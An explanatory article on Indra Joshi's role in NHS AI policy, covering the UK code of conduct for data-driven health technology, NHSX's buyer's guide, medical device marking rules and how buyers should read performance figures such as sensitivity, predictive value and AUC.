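# Indra Joshi and the UK code of conduct and buyer's guide for AI in health care

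## Joshi's role and how the two documents came about

Indra Joshi is a British doctor who led work on artificial intelligence (AI) for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, first at NHS England, the body that runs the service, and then at NHSX, the government unit that set its technology policy from 2019 to 2022. Two pieces of guidance from those years deal with how AI products get into hospitals and clinics. The code of conduct for data-driven health and care technology ("the code") is a set of ten voluntary principles for suppliers, which the Department of Health and Social Care issued in draft in September 2018 and revised in February 2019. *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* ("the buyer's guide"), which NHSX published in September 2020, consists of ten questions for organisations buying AI products. Joshi is a named author of the buyer's guide, but her part in the code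 is less clear.

### Joshi, NHSX and the NHS AI Lab

Joshi earned a medical degree at University College London, trained in emergency medicine and spent about ten years in clinical and other NHS roles. In 2016 she became clinical adviser on digital urgent and emergency care at NHS England. By October 2018, a month after the draft code appeared, she was clinical lead for Empower the Person, NHS England's portfolio of digital services for the public, according to Zenith Global Health's *Meet our Keynote Speaker* (2018). An undated NHS England staff biography, *Dr Indra Joshi*, adds "policy for AI" to that job. She moved to NHSX in 2019, at first still as clinical lead for Empower the Person, then became head of digital health and later director of AI, her title in an official list in *Regulating AI in health and care* (2020). In 2022 she joined the software company Palantir.

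Matt Hancock, then Health Secretary, created NHSX in early 2019 to bring together technology teams from his department, NHS England and NHS Improvement. Matthew Gould ran NHSX, which set national policy on technology and data and used its budget to commission projects from NHS Digital. NHS England absorbed NHSX in February 2022.

The NHS AI Lab was NHSX's largest AI programme. The government announced the £250 million Lab on 8 August 2019, in *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence*. It placed the Lab inside NHSX, in partnership with the Accelerated Access Collaborative, which works to bring new treatments and technologies into the NHS faster. The plans included speeding up the reading of mammograms, forecasting bed numbers and inspecting algorithms already in use. NHSX (2019) acknowledged that most examples of AI in health were "at best, proofs of concept"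 in small and tightly controlled settings. It also said that any company working with the NHS through the Lab would have to comply with the code, which gave it some force even though it was voluntary.

"Lab" is a slightly misleading name, because much of the work was handing out money and writing guidance. After a year, NHS England's *The NHS AI Lab* reported a national database of over 29,000 chest images for Covid-19 research and an award scheme worth £140 million over three years. The scheme's first round had drawn more than 500 applications, and £50 million had gone to 42 technologies.

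### The code, from draft to revision

In *New government code of conduct for data driven technologies* (2018), the law firm Taylor Wessing illustrated the need for a code with a 2015 deal between the Royal Free, a London hospital, and Google's AI company DeepMind. According to the firm, the parties used a template NHS contract that did not fit the arrangement, and as a result Google received large amounts of patient data that the project did not cover. The firm thought the code's principles would help prevent a repeat.

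Lord O'Shaughnessy, a health minister, announced the draft on 5 September 2018 at an NHS conference. In the official announcement, *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* (2018), he described its ten principles as "the rules of engagement between industry and the health and care system". The government made five commitments in return, which the law firm Covington summarised on LexBlog:

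- simplify regulation and funding;
- create an environment that allows experiments;
- encourage the health and care system to adopt innovation;
- improve openness and interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange data;
- listen to users.

In *Breaking down the UK's code of conduct for data-driven healthcare technology*, the journalist Leontina Postelnicu doubted that the government could meet its commitments, pointing out that much of the NHS still ran on paper and that many of its computer systems could not exchange data.

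The department had expected the draft to become an agreed standard in December 2018. The revision came out on 19 February 2019 instead, when Hancock announced it in the House of Commons. The official press release presented it as a new code, but according to the Society for Computers and Law, a body for technology lawyers, the changes were mainly shortening, reordering and replacing references to the European data protection regulation with references to the Data Protection Act 2018 (*Updated Code of Conduct for use of AI in NHS systems published*, 2019).

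That is broadly right, though one principle changed in substance. In the draft, the principle on algorithms called for the evidence behind the choice of algorithm and a plan for ongoing monitoring of its performance. The headline of the revised version, now Principle 7, leaves out both and adds an ethical examination of how the product uses data and an account of how it will fit into care. The principle on evidence also gained the words "value for money".

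Digital Health's *Ten principles of NHS AI code of conduct published* (2019) printed the revised list in full. In shortened form, it requires suppliers to:

1. Understand the users, their needs and the context.
2. Define the outcome and the technology's contribution to it.
3. Follow the guidelines that apply to each use of data.
4. Be fair, transparent and accountable about the data.
5. Use open standards.
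6. Be open about the limitations of the data and the algorithms.
7. Show the type of algorithm, the ethical examination of data use, the plan for validating performance and the fit with care.
8. Produce evidence that the product works for its intended use and gives value for money.
9. Build security into the design.
10. Define the commercial strategy.

According to Joshi and Morley (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, most of the code's principles reflected existing regulation or NHS guidance, and only Principles 7, 8 and 10 were "entirely new". Those three needed further policy work, and Principle 8 led to the NICE Evidence Standards Framework, which matches the strength of evidence to the risk of a product. The code was in its third version by late 2019, according to *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, and in January 2021 the department published an updated guide with twelve principles.

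### "Ethics is our competitive advantage"

Joshi and Jessica Morley, a technology adviser at the department, explained the reasoning behind the code on a government blog the day after Hancock's announcement. *Ethics is our competitive advantage* (Joshi and Morley, 2019) begins by describing breast screening in 2029, when a model flags a woman at heightened risk and an algorithm compares her mammogram with millions of NHS scans in seconds. They then warn that the NHS could go "very wrong" on the way there if it neglects issues like transparency, liability and bias.

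Their title is an economic claim. They argue that developers who produce ethical and responsible technology have an advantage over their competitors, and that if enough of them work in the UK, the advantage passes to the economy and to society as a whole. The post offers no evidence that developers gain this advantage, and it isn't obvious that they do, because good conduct wins sales only if buyers can recognise it and care about it. A year and a half later, in *A buyer's guide to AI in health and care*, Joshi and Cushnan (2020) still described it as difficult to tell different vendors' technologies apart. One could read the buyer's guide as an attempt to fill this gap in the 2019 argument by teaching customers what to ask.

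The post also calls for keeping "society in the loop, not just the human in the loop". A human in the loop is a person who checks or approves a machine's output. That safeguard covers individual decisions, but not whether the system should exist in that form at all. Joshi and Morley never quite define "society in the loop". They come closest when they ask for technology that respects human rights and enables participation, and insist on hearing "all voices in the NHS", including people who cannot or do not want to deal with it digitally.

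They argue that responsibility belongs to the whole system: policymakers, regulators, the commissioners who plan and pay for care, hospitals, vendors, researchers, carers, insurers and the organisations that control data. But a duty shared this widely may end up with nobody. In a chapter for the report that Joshi and Morley edited later that year, Eleonora Harwich and Claudia Martinez give the example of the data that developers used to train algorithms. No regulator directly oversaw its quality, so no one was responsible for preventing bias in the resulting tools.

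The post takes a fairly reasonable middle position on regulation. It expresses a love of innovation and a fear that too many rules would stop good products, and it calls for clear boundaries within which technology can develop freely. It also admits that the NHS still had to get much clearer about what good practice looks like under Principles 7 and 10. A voluntary code cannot stop a company that ignores it, so any enforceable boundary had to come from elsewhere, chiefly the law on medical devices and data protection.

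### From the 2019 report to the buyer's guide

Morley and Joshi published an article on AI policy in the journal *Eurohealth* in July 2019. On 30 October 2019, NHSX published a much longer work that the two of them edited, *Artificial Intelligence: How to get it right* ("the 2019 report"). NHSX's launch post, *The NHS Artificial Intelligence Lab* (2019), confirms this date, although some accounts give 2018 and the copy on the NHS website is dated 28 January 2022.

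The 2019 report explains the code and makes the case for the NHS AI Lab. It also shows how young the market was. The report combines a survey of developers with a scan of products around the world, which found 132 for diagnosis or screening, covering 70 conditions. Just under half of all the products available had market authorisation. Only a third of UK developers thought their product would be ready for use at scale within a year.

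During the Covid-19 pandemic, health organisations received many proposals for AI products that might ease the pressure on them, and NHSX wrote a short *Buyer's Checklist for AI in Health and Care*. It was out by 13 May 2020, when Gray's *NHSX Publishes "Buyer's Checklist" for AI Solutions* (2020) listed its ten questions for Covington's readers. The checklist drew on the code, as Digital Health's *NHSX publishes AI buyers guide to ensure safety and efficiency* (2020) reported, and NHSX promised a fuller version within months.

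That version, the buyer's guide, replaced the checklist on 8 September 2020. It also has ten questions, though not the same ten. The checklist had separate questions on computing requirements and on compatibility with existing systems, and the buyer's guide folds both into a broader one about whether the product will work in practice. A question about intellectual property became part of the advice on contracts. The question about building a culture of ethical responsibility is new. Joshi and Cushnan sort the questions into four groups:

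- **Problem identification:** what the problem is, and whether AI is the right solution (question 1).
- **Product assessment:** whether the product meets regulatory standards and performs as the manufacturer claims (questions 2 and 3).
- **Implementation considerations:** whether it will work locally, with support from staff and patients, an ethical culture, data protection and maintenance (questions 4 to 8).
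- **Procurement and delivery:** whether the purchase is fair and competitive and the contract sound (questions 9 and 10).

The buyer's guide covers products that vendors sell as ready to use, not joint research projects. It recommends "caution and healthy scepticism" to its intended readers, who include clinical leads, senior managers and procurement staff, but is not meant to scare them off. According to Joshi (2020) in *Ensuring the UK is a destination of choice for AI development*, the practical reason for writing the guide was that local NHS organisations would buy the tools themselves in many cases.

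### Who wrote what

The web version and the PDF of *A Buyer's Guide to AI in Health and Care* both list two authors, Joshi and her NHSX colleague Dominic Cushnan. The PDF, whose cover is dated November 2020, also thanks 39 contributors by name, including hospital doctors and staff of the Care Quality Commission, the Information Commissioner's Office and the medical device regulator.

None of the 39 is listed under The PSC, a consultancy that says it played a large part. The PSC's *Supporting buyers of AI in health and care* says that the firm supported the checklist together with the AI company Faculty. In *How to make better decisions about using AI in health and care*, Lorie and Weiss use both "supported" and the much stronger "we wrote" about the buyer's guide. They add that The PSC developed the accompanying assessment template from existing work at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital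 trust. Most likely, consultants did much of the drafting while Joshi and Cushnan directed the work and took responsibility for the text, but no published account sets out who did what.

The code has no title page listing its authors. The department issued it, and the September 2018 announcement quotes only the minister, O'Shaughnessy, which may be why Taylor Wessing called him its author, though ministers seldom draft such guidance themselves. Morley has the strongest claim to authorship. Her biography, BMJ Future Health's *Jessica Morley*, describes her "leading the development and co-authoring" of the code at the department, but does not name her co-authors.

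Joshi may well be one of them. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, reported that the government drew up the revised code with NHS England, where Joshi had been working on digital health. The Org's *Indra Joshi*, a career profile on an aggregator site and so a weak source, states that she developed it there. In August 2019 NHSX credited the code to its own AI team and called Morley and Joshi its "AI leads", though NHSX did not yet exist when the draft came out. The February 2019 blog post refers to "our updated Code of Conduct", and Morley and Joshi are both named on the 2019 report's chapter about the code.

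Joshi was therefore one of the two officials who publicly explained and developed the code from February 2019 onwards. This does not show that she wrote any particular part of the 2018 draft, and no official source names the people who did. Crediting the code to a single author would be misleading in any case, because the department used a Delphi process, in which experts comment on a text over several rounds. The Health Research Authority's *Updated Code of Conduct for the application of data-driven technologies* (2019) also credits industry, academics and patient groups with helping to draw up the revised principles.

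## What the code asked suppliers to disclose, and how compliance was checked

Four of the code's ten principles deal mainly with disclosure. Principles 3, 4 and 6 cover the data behind a product, and Principle 7 covers the algorithm. The code was voluntary, but the data principles largely restate data protection law, so a supplier could not safely ignore them. Principle 7 was new, and NHSX did not publish a procedure for following it until October 2019, eight months after the revised code came out.

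### Data and its limits

Under Principle 4, suppliers should be fair, transparent and accountable about the data they use. The lawyers Hale and Drabu (2018) explain what this meant in the draft code in *Unleashing the potential of data-driven health and care*. A supplier had to draw a data flow map showing which personal data the product used, how, on what legal basis and with what safeguards. It also had to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a structured review of privacy risks. The revised code kept the requirement for this assessment, according to Pinsent Masons.

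Principle 3, on following the guidelines for each use of data, grew out of a draft principle on proportionality. The draft required suppliers to be able to tell members of the public why they needed the data. It also referred to the national data opt-out, which since May 2018 has let patients refuse the use of their health data for anything beyond their own care. The opt-out does not cover fully anonymous data. Hale and Drabu warn suppliers not to confuse anonymous data with pseudonymised data, which someone can still combine with other records to identify the patient. The law treats pseudonymised data as personal data.

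Suppliers had a practical reason to be open as well as a legal one. Out-Law's *Code on data-driven health technologies developed in the UK* reported a KPMG survey of 2,000 UK adults, published when the draft appeared. In it, 56% were happy to share personal data with the NHS if this improved the service, but only 15% would share data with pharmaceutical companies. A company that builds AI from NHS records is hard to place between the two, since it uses NHS data but is a private business.

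Principle 6 requires openness about the limitations of the data. It says developers should train algorithms "to understand the levels of data quality first" and then to do their main task. This probably means that a product should check whether its input is good enough before it produces a result. The draft also called for continuous anomaly detection, meaning constant checks for unusual data.

A hypothetical tool might read chest X-rays as soon as a hospital takes them and move those with a suspected collapsed lung or tumour to the top of the radiologist's queue. Under Principle 6, it would first check for blurred or badly exposed images and leave those to a person.

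### What Principle 7 requires

Principle 7 tells developers to show the algorithm clearly and to be open about how it learns. The revised code, as Pinsent Masons quote it, asks for a specification that covers:

- what the algorithm does;
- its known strengths and limitations;
- its learning method;
- whether it is ready for use or still in training;
- how someone decided that its use is acceptable in this setting;
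- what it may mean for resources.

The code treats transparency as most important for algorithms with a higher potential for harm. The draft based this on "article 12 of the GDPR, 'the right to explanation'". That basis was weak because Article 12 of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, governs how organisations communicate with people about their data and does not contain the phrase "right to explanation". The revised code refers instead to people's rights under the Data Protection Act 2018.

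Developers still had little idea how much to write or for whom, as Joshi and Morley had acknowledged in *Ethics is our competitive advantage*. NHSX then worked with the think tank Future Advocacy and with academic, industry and patient groups on a how-to guide for developers. The guide, set out in the 2019 report, covers a stakeholder analysis, five specific steps and publication of the results.

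The procedure mattered most for adaptive algorithms, which keep changing after release. According to Joshi and Morley, the NICE Evidence Standards Framework, written for Principle 8, did not cover these algorithms, so they would need separate standards, including for Principle 7.

### One product through the procedure

The developer starts by listing everyone the product affects, directly or indirectly, and filling in two tables. The original PDF from NHSX shows both. The value matrix has a row for each group of stakeholders and four columns, taken from the Alan Turing Institute, for their concerns about dignity, wellbeing, connection with other people, and justice and the public interest. The consequence matrix has the same rows and columns, but here the developer judges whether the product helps or harms each concern, perhaps with traffic-light colours. Part of the consequence matrix for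 the X-ray tool might look like this:

| Stakeholders | Dignity | Wellbeing | Connection | Justice and public interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose scan the tool flags | Amber: may not know that software read the scan | Green: a radiologist looks sooner | Amber: may get bad news with little warning | Green: urgent cases wait less |
| Patients whose illness the tool misses | Amber: may not know why they waited | Red: wait longer than before | Amber: may find nobody who can explain the delay | Red if the tool misses more cases in some ethnic groups |
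| Radiologists | Amber: may feel pressure to agree with the tool | Green: less worry about urgent scans in the backlog | Amber: less discussion with colleagues about priorities | Green: more time for difficult cases |

The second row is the most useful because a developer who thinks only about the scans that move up the queue can easily forget that others have to move down. NHSX wanted developers to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, which makes sense because some of these effects would appear only once the tool was in use.

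Next the developer reports what kind of algorithm the product uses, how it was trained and what care went into obtaining the data. Joshi and Morley suggest existing formats for this. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and what is missing. An alternative, the Open Data Institute's Data Ethics Canvas, is a set of prompts about the ethics of using the data. A model card describes the trained model, including what it is for and how well it performs in different groups. The datasheet for the X-ray tool might show that nearly all the training images came from fixed machines in two teaching hospitals, and the model card might show that the tool misses more collapsed lungs on images from portable machines. A hospital that takes many X-rays at the bedside would want to know both.

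Developers should also provide evidence that the algorithm works. They should submit the product for external validation, meaning a test on independent data that they have not had access to, against standard datasets "as and when these become available", since for most purposes none existed yet. They should also follow standard reporting frameworks. These were necessary, according to the 2019 report, because a review of over 20,000 studies of diagnostic algorithms had found that many left out basic details about the patients or the data.

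The same step calls for a plan for continuous audit. The developer tells NHSX as early as possible how it will audit the product, what inputs and outputs it expects, how it arrived at them and how they are likely to affect each group of stakeholders. For the X-ray tool, the plan might state that the tool should flag around 8% of scans, and that a monthly figure of 15% would trigger an investigation. This restores the ongoing monitoring that the revision had removed from the headline of Principle 7. But the procedure does not specify what NHSX would do with the plan, or who would check the figures later.

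A product that works well can still cause problems elsewhere in the hospital, so the developer has to identify the care pathway it changes, the pathways connected to it and the likely effects on each. The 2019 report gives the example of a diabetes tool that affects heart and kidney care, because many patients with diabetes need both. The X-ray tool would send more people for CT scans, and sooner. If the hospital has no spare CT appointments, patients with suspected tumours will wait for the scan instead, and may delay patients from other clinics. The report also warns that faster diagnosis in general could mean longer and more anxious waits for treatment.

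The fourth step is to explain the algorithm to the people who act on its output and the people whose care depends on it. Developers have to be clear about how far a decision is automatic and how far a person takes part. They use the stakeholder analysis to work out what a "meaningful explanation" is for each group, and patient groups help them with the wording. A radiologist might want to know which part of the image led the tool to flag it and where the tool often goes wrong. A patient may only need to hear that software moved the scan up the queue and that a doctor then read it.

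If an explanation is still too complicated for a lay person, the developer should support a third party that patients trust, such as a charity for people with the disease, to act as their advocate. This is sensible, but a charity that depends on the developer for information, and possibly for money, is not well placed to criticise the product.

The fifth step is to record how this use of the algorithm was judged acceptable. The evidence can come from user research, patient groups or a citizens' jury (a panel of ordinary people who hear evidence and give a verdict). Developers should document the reasons openly and keep monitoring how users react. For the X-ray tool, the record might explain why a panel accepted software that reorders the queue but rejected software that clears normal scans without a radiologist.

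Finally, the developer publishes the results. This is the least detailed step in the procedure, a single line that does not specify where to publish, how much detail to give or what a company may keep confidential. The procedure also sets no pass mark at any stage. A developer could complete every step for a mediocre product, which is acceptable if somebody reads the documents and decides not to buy it.

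The buyer's guide covers explanation from the hospital's side. Joshi and Cushnan take a set of tasks from guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute wrote on explaining AI decisions. The two bodies were still researching it when the 2019 report came out. The buyer's guide also recommends "no surprises" communication with patients, who should not discover by accident that AI played a part in their care. Under Principle 7 the supplier works out what a good explanation would be, but the hospital usually has to give it, and can't do so well if the supplier has disclosed too little.

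### A voluntary code with no inspector

The draft code was voluntary, but Out-Law reported that the government planned to enforce its standards later and to introduce a "Kitemark", a quality mark that would help NHS buyers recognise companies that followed the code. In the meantime, the department hoped companies would sign up for the sake of their reputation. Hale and Drabu thought enforcement would be critical to the code's success and that NHS contracts might come to include it.

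NHSX's own plan for checking compliance was a "Self-Assurance Portal", which it was developing with University College London in 2019. Joshi and Morley's report describes it as an online workbook version of the code. For each new product, developers would answer questions on every principle and supply evidence. One question under Principle 3 was whether the product used data only for the purpose for which it gathered them. Developers could then use charts to compare their answers with those of others.

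It is unclear whether the portal ever opened. A service with a related purpose, meant to help developers and buyers understand the regulations, did go ahead. NHSX's *NICE AI Regulation Service alpha assessment* (2022) records that an early version passed its review in October 2021, but nothing shows that the service grew out of the portal. Even a working portal would have collected only what suppliers chose to report about themselves. It might have made them think harder about each principle, but it would not have caught a supplier that gave false answers.

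### What developers reported in 2019

The best evidence on compliance is NHSX's State of the Nation survey of AI developers, which ran for four weeks in May and June 2019. Almost a third of respondents were not following the code or not sure whether they were. The main reason they gave was not knowing it existed. The share among all developers was probably higher, because those who answer an NHSX survey are likely to follow NHS policy more closely than those who don't. NHSX responded by making clear in all funding applications that it expected compliance.

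Only about half of the developers had sought ethical approval at the start of development. Yet Harwich and Martinez write in the same report that building software with medical data always counts as research and needs approval from the Health Research Authority, and about 57% of the products relied on patient data. The published results don't show how many of these products lacked approval, and some developers may have applied later, but probably not all of them obtained it. Most developers also did not know what commercial arrangement gave them access to their data, so they could hardly have been transparent about it.

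The web version of the report prints the survey's figures on bias and explainability as percentages, but the answers to each question add up to 111 or 112. The figures are almost certainly numbers of products, because another chart in the NHSX PDF covers 112 products and its rows also add up to 112. The last column below gives the recalculated percentages.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Don't know | Share of yes |
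|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have you assessed possible bias in your data? | 81 | 14 | 17 | 72% |
| Have you considered whether the system is fair? | 84 | 13 | 15 | 75% |
| Have you built explainability into the design? | 83 | 9 | 19 | 75% |
| Are you setting up ways to make the reasons for outputs understandable? | 96 | 5 | 11 | 86% |
| Will you seek separate data for testing? | 71 | 23 | 18 | 63% |
| Will you seek separate data for validation? | 76 | 21 | 15 | 68% |

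These numbers are fairly high for a young industry, but ticking "yes" was easy and nobody checked the answers. The third and fourth rows show that developers of at least 13 products were preparing to explain a system's outputs but could not confirm that they had designed it to be explainable. They may not have reached that stage yet. But explanations are difficult to add later, so it makes sense to raise the matter early, as Principle 7 does.

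### Criticism of the code

The Academy of Medical Sciences' *Response to code of conduct for data driven health and care technology* objected that understanding users' needs, the first principle, was not enough. Carol Dezateux, who chaired the steering group for the Academy's work on data-driven technologies, wanted patients and the public to be "active and meaningful partners" in development. The criticism is fair to the ten principles, since none of them mentions patients as partners. It applies less to the later procedure for Principle 7, which involves patient groups and citizens' juries, although the developer still chooses whom to consult and what to do with the answers.

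The objection is a little awkward for the code because participation is one of its four stated ethical principles. The other three are respect for persons, respect for human rights and accounting for decisions. All four come from a 2015 report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology.

Joseph Savirimuthu, a legal scholar, makes a different complaint in a book chapter on the code. He argues that only some of its principles fully reflect how data protection law already sets standards and regulates risk, and that the code therefore adds complexity and uncertainty. He has a point, because the law requires an impact assessment whenever the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk, and a developer who saw the same assessment in a voluntary code might well have thought it was optional. But many developers in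 2019 did not know their legal duties, and a short list in plain English was probably more useful to them than the legislation.

### The 2021 guide to good practice

The code's replacement, *A guide to good practice for digital and data-driven health technologies*, had a somewhat different purpose, although Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care Publishes Updated Guidance* (2021) describes it as an update. The guide's overview, which appears under the same title on the AI Standards Hub, says it is meant to help innovators understand what the NHS looks for when it buys. A product that follows the guide from the start should already meet many of the criteria when it reaches procurement.

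The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *Good practice for digital health technologies* summarises the guide's twelve principles. Clinical safety, technical assurance, regulation and usability now have their own principles, and the code's data principles are grouped under data protection and data transparency, but none of the twelve is about the algorithm itself. In the firm's summary, the closest requirement to the old Principle 7 is under data transparency, where suppliers must be open about the strengths and limitations of the training data compared with the data the product will meet in use. This is useful but much narrower than the specification and the five steps of 2019, perhaps because the guide covers all digital products, most of which contain no AI.

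The guide's first principle is that suppliers should follow the government's Data Ethics Framework. The current version, the *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, dates from December 2025 and is written for public servants, so suppliers have to work out which parts apply to them.

In July 2026, the Health Research Authority's *Extra reading on data regulations*, a page on the NHS's advice site for developers and buyers of AI, still listed the department's 2021 guide. The page is labelled as best practice, with the note "Although not legally required, it's an essential activity." The same note appears on the site's advice about the quality of training data, the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Avoiding algorithmic bias*, which tells developers to prioritise data quality if they want to build products that the NHS will buy.

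## How a buyer tests whether a product is safe and works

Information from suppliers is useful only if someone at the hospital can judge it. Questions 2, 3 and 4 of the buyer's guide cover how to judge it, starting with legal approval.

### Legal approval

Software that supports decisions about a patient's care is usually a medical device in law. To sell it in Great Britain, the manufacturer needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets European rules, or the British UKCA mark, introduced in January 2021. In the State of the Nation survey of 2019, half of the developers did not intend to seek a CE mark, most often because they thought medical device classification did not apply to them. Joshi and Morley suspected a general misunderstanding, since it was often unclear whether an algorithm counted as a device.

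A buyer should start with the intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the product may do and under what conditions. This statement appears on the declaration of conformity, the CE certificate and the instructions for use. For the hypothetical X-ray tool, the intended use might be to prioritise chest X-rays of adults for a radiologist to read. The manufacturer's evidence would no longer apply if a hospital used the tool on children or let it clear normal scans without a radiologist, because both fall outside the intended use.

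A product's risk class depends on its intended use and runs from I (the lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Manufacturers work out the class themselves, so Joshi and Cushnan provide a flow chart for checking their answer. Every device needs a technical file that includes a clinical evaluation. The boundary between Class I and Class IIa matters most because an independent organisation, called a notified body, must also certify any product above Class I. The maker of a Class I product decides for itself that the product meets the requirements, signs the declaration and applies the mark.

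Under the EU's old Medical Devices Directive, AI systems that support clinical decisions could be sold as Class I devices, which their makers certified themselves. This was a serious gap, because a hospital could buy software with a valid CE mark that nobody outside the company had examined. The EU's newer Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, moved almost all AI systems up to at least Class IIa, but self-certified products already on the market kept their status for a transition period.

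Joshi and Cushnan therefore call the mark "a minimum threshold". They advise buyers to review the clinical evidence themselves, especially for Class I devices, and point out that buyers can ask for the whole technical file. Even an audited mark can't show that a product suits a particular hospital's scanners and patients, or that it is better than what the hospital already does. By law, an AI system that analyses and reports scans independently of a health professional must also be registered as a service with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care services.

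### CE and UKCA marks in 2026

According to the buyer's guide, Great Britain would recognise CE marks until 30 June 2023, but the government has since extended the deadline. Under *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026), manufacturers can sell devices until 30 June 2030 if the devices comply with the newer EU regulation. For devices certified under the old directive, the limit is 30 June 2028 or the date the certificate expires, whichever comes first.

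On 21 October 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) announced that it wants to drop the 2030 limit on recognising CE-marked devices. Parliament still has to approve this, according to EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026). Devices under the old directive would get only a short extension, to the end of 2028. Of the 1,056 responses to the consultation, 608 supported indefinite recognition for all the devices, but seven of the nine patient groups that replied opposed it. More than 90% of the devices registered for use in the UK have a CE mark, as Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026) reported, so ending recognition would have badly disrupted supply.

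The UKCA mark remains available. The MHRA plans to turn it into a specialist route for innovative products new to the market, including AI, informed by the findings of a National Commission, according to Digital Health's *MHRA consults on indefinite recognition of CE-marked MedTech*.

The warning about Class I still applies. A manufacturer that certified its own AI product under the old directive before 26 May 2021 can keep selling it in Great Britain until June 2028, even if the newer regulation would require an outside audit. Under the EU rule that Joshi and Cushnan describe, such a product loses its exemption if it changes significantly, for example through a new model. A hospital offered one in late 2026 should therefore ask whether its model is more than five years old.

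### The two clinical safety standards

A CE mark applies to the device as the manufacturer sells it. Two NHS standards for managing risk also cover health software that is not a medical device, such as a tool that matches patients leaving hospital with care home places. DCB 0129 applies to the supplier and DCB 0160 to the organisation that deploys the product.

Under DCB 0129, the supplier keeps a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the supplier has done about each risk. Before releasing a version of the product, the supplier also writes a clinical safety case report that summarises the risks and the product's overall safety. The buyer can ask for both documents, and for the supplier's plan and system for managing risk. A Clinical Safety Officer, a clinician with software experience and NHS training for the role, has to sign off the work.

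DCB 0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks in its own setting too. The supplier of the X-ray tool might log the hazard that the software misses a collapsed lung, and reduce it by lowering the threshold for flagging a scan. Scans at the bottom of the hospital's queue might still wait over a weekend because nobody is on duty to read them. Both assessments are necessary because the supplier can't know the hospital's rota and the hospital can't know how the software fails.

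### What the performance figures mean

Question 3 is the most technical part of the buyer's guide. It starts with the point that a prediction has to support some practical action, so even an accurate model is not worth buying if staff can't act on its predictions.

For a model that sorts patients into positive and negative cases, Joshi and Cushnan concentrate on sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model correctly classifies as negative. Most such models produce a probability between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

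The figures in the table below are invented for illustration. A hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. It compares one model at two thresholds with a useless model that labels everyone healthy.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | "Everyone is healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Ill people found | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 20 | 100 |
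| False alarms | 495 | 198 | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | 15.4% | 28.8% | None (no positives) |
| Negative predictive value | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 97.82% | 99% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, and here the useless model has the best score. Because 9,900 of the 10,000 people are healthy, a model can be 99% accurate without finding a single patient. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a supplier's claim of "95% accuracy" for a rare disease.

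The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill. At the lower threshold the model flags 585 people, of whom 90, or about 15%, are ill. More than five out of six alerts that staff see are therefore false, although sensitivity and specificity both sound high. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are healthy, looks excellent in every column, mainly because the disease is rare.

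These values change with the setting. If the same model, at the lower threshold, were used on 10,000 patients in a specialist clinic where 2,000 were ill, it would correctly flag 1,800 of them and wrongly flag 400 healthy patients, for a positive predictive value of 82%. A figure from a specialist hospital can therefore badly mislead an organisation that wants the product for screening.

Joshi and Cushnan tell buyers to expect a table called a confusion matrix from every supplier. Their example, in the PDF of the buyer's guide, covers 10,000 patients. The model finds 97 of 100 positive cases and raises 210 false alarms. Its sensitivity is about 97% and its specificity about 98%, but fewer than a third of its positive results are correct. The PDF misprints 9,690 as 9,960 in its calculation of the negative predictive value, though the result is right.

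No threshold is correct for every use. In the illustration, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids 297 false alarms but misses ten more patients, which is about 30 false alarms avoided for each extra missed case. That may be a good exchange if a false alarm leads to surgery, and a bad one if it leads only to a second look at a scan. Joshi and Cushnan similarly say that early breast cancer screening needs high sensitivity to avoid sending home someone with a tumour, whereas specificity may matter more later, when a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment.

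They also recommend the area under the curve (AUC), which measures a model without depending on any one threshold. The curve usually plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show how a model performs at the threshold a hospital chooses. The first two columns of the table have the same AUC because they come from the same model, yet one has two and a half times as many false alarms as the other. Joshi and Cushnan acknowledge that the score is hard to translate into practical conclusions and can mislead when a disease is rare.

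Buyers need different measures for models that predict a quantity, such as the number of beds a hospital will need. The mean absolute error is the average size of a model's mistakes. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared mistake, which gives large mistakes more weight. Suppose one model is wrong by four beds on each of five days, and another is wrong by two beds on four days and by twelve on the fifth. Both have a mean absolute error of 4, but their root mean square errors are 4 and about 5.7. A hospital that can find four extra beds but not twelve should prefer the first model.

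### Validation, robustness and fairness

All these figures depend on the data used to produce them. Buyers should expect at least retrospective validation, a test on older data that was not used to train the model. Joshi and Cushnan compare training data to past exam papers and validation data to this year's exam. If the two overlap, the model may have memorised the answers. Performance normally drops somewhat between training and validation, so if a supplier reports no drop, either the model is very good or some validation data leaked into the training data.

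In internal validation, the developer tests the product on a part of its dataset that it held back from training. This is easy to arrange, but the test images come from the same hospitals and machines as the training images. The procedure for Principle 7 also calls for external validation, which is stricter because a third party runs the test without the developer's involvement. The data may come from a similar population or a deliberately different one, from a later period, or from another make of scanner. For the X-ray tool, trained mostly on images from fixed machines in two teaching hospitals, the most informative test would use images from portable machines in a district hospital.

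Prospective evaluation runs the model on live data at the site. It can show whether staff notice the output and act on it, which testing on old scans cannot. Joshi and Cushnan treat it as a possible next step but do not require it, which seems too lenient for a product that determines which patients wait.

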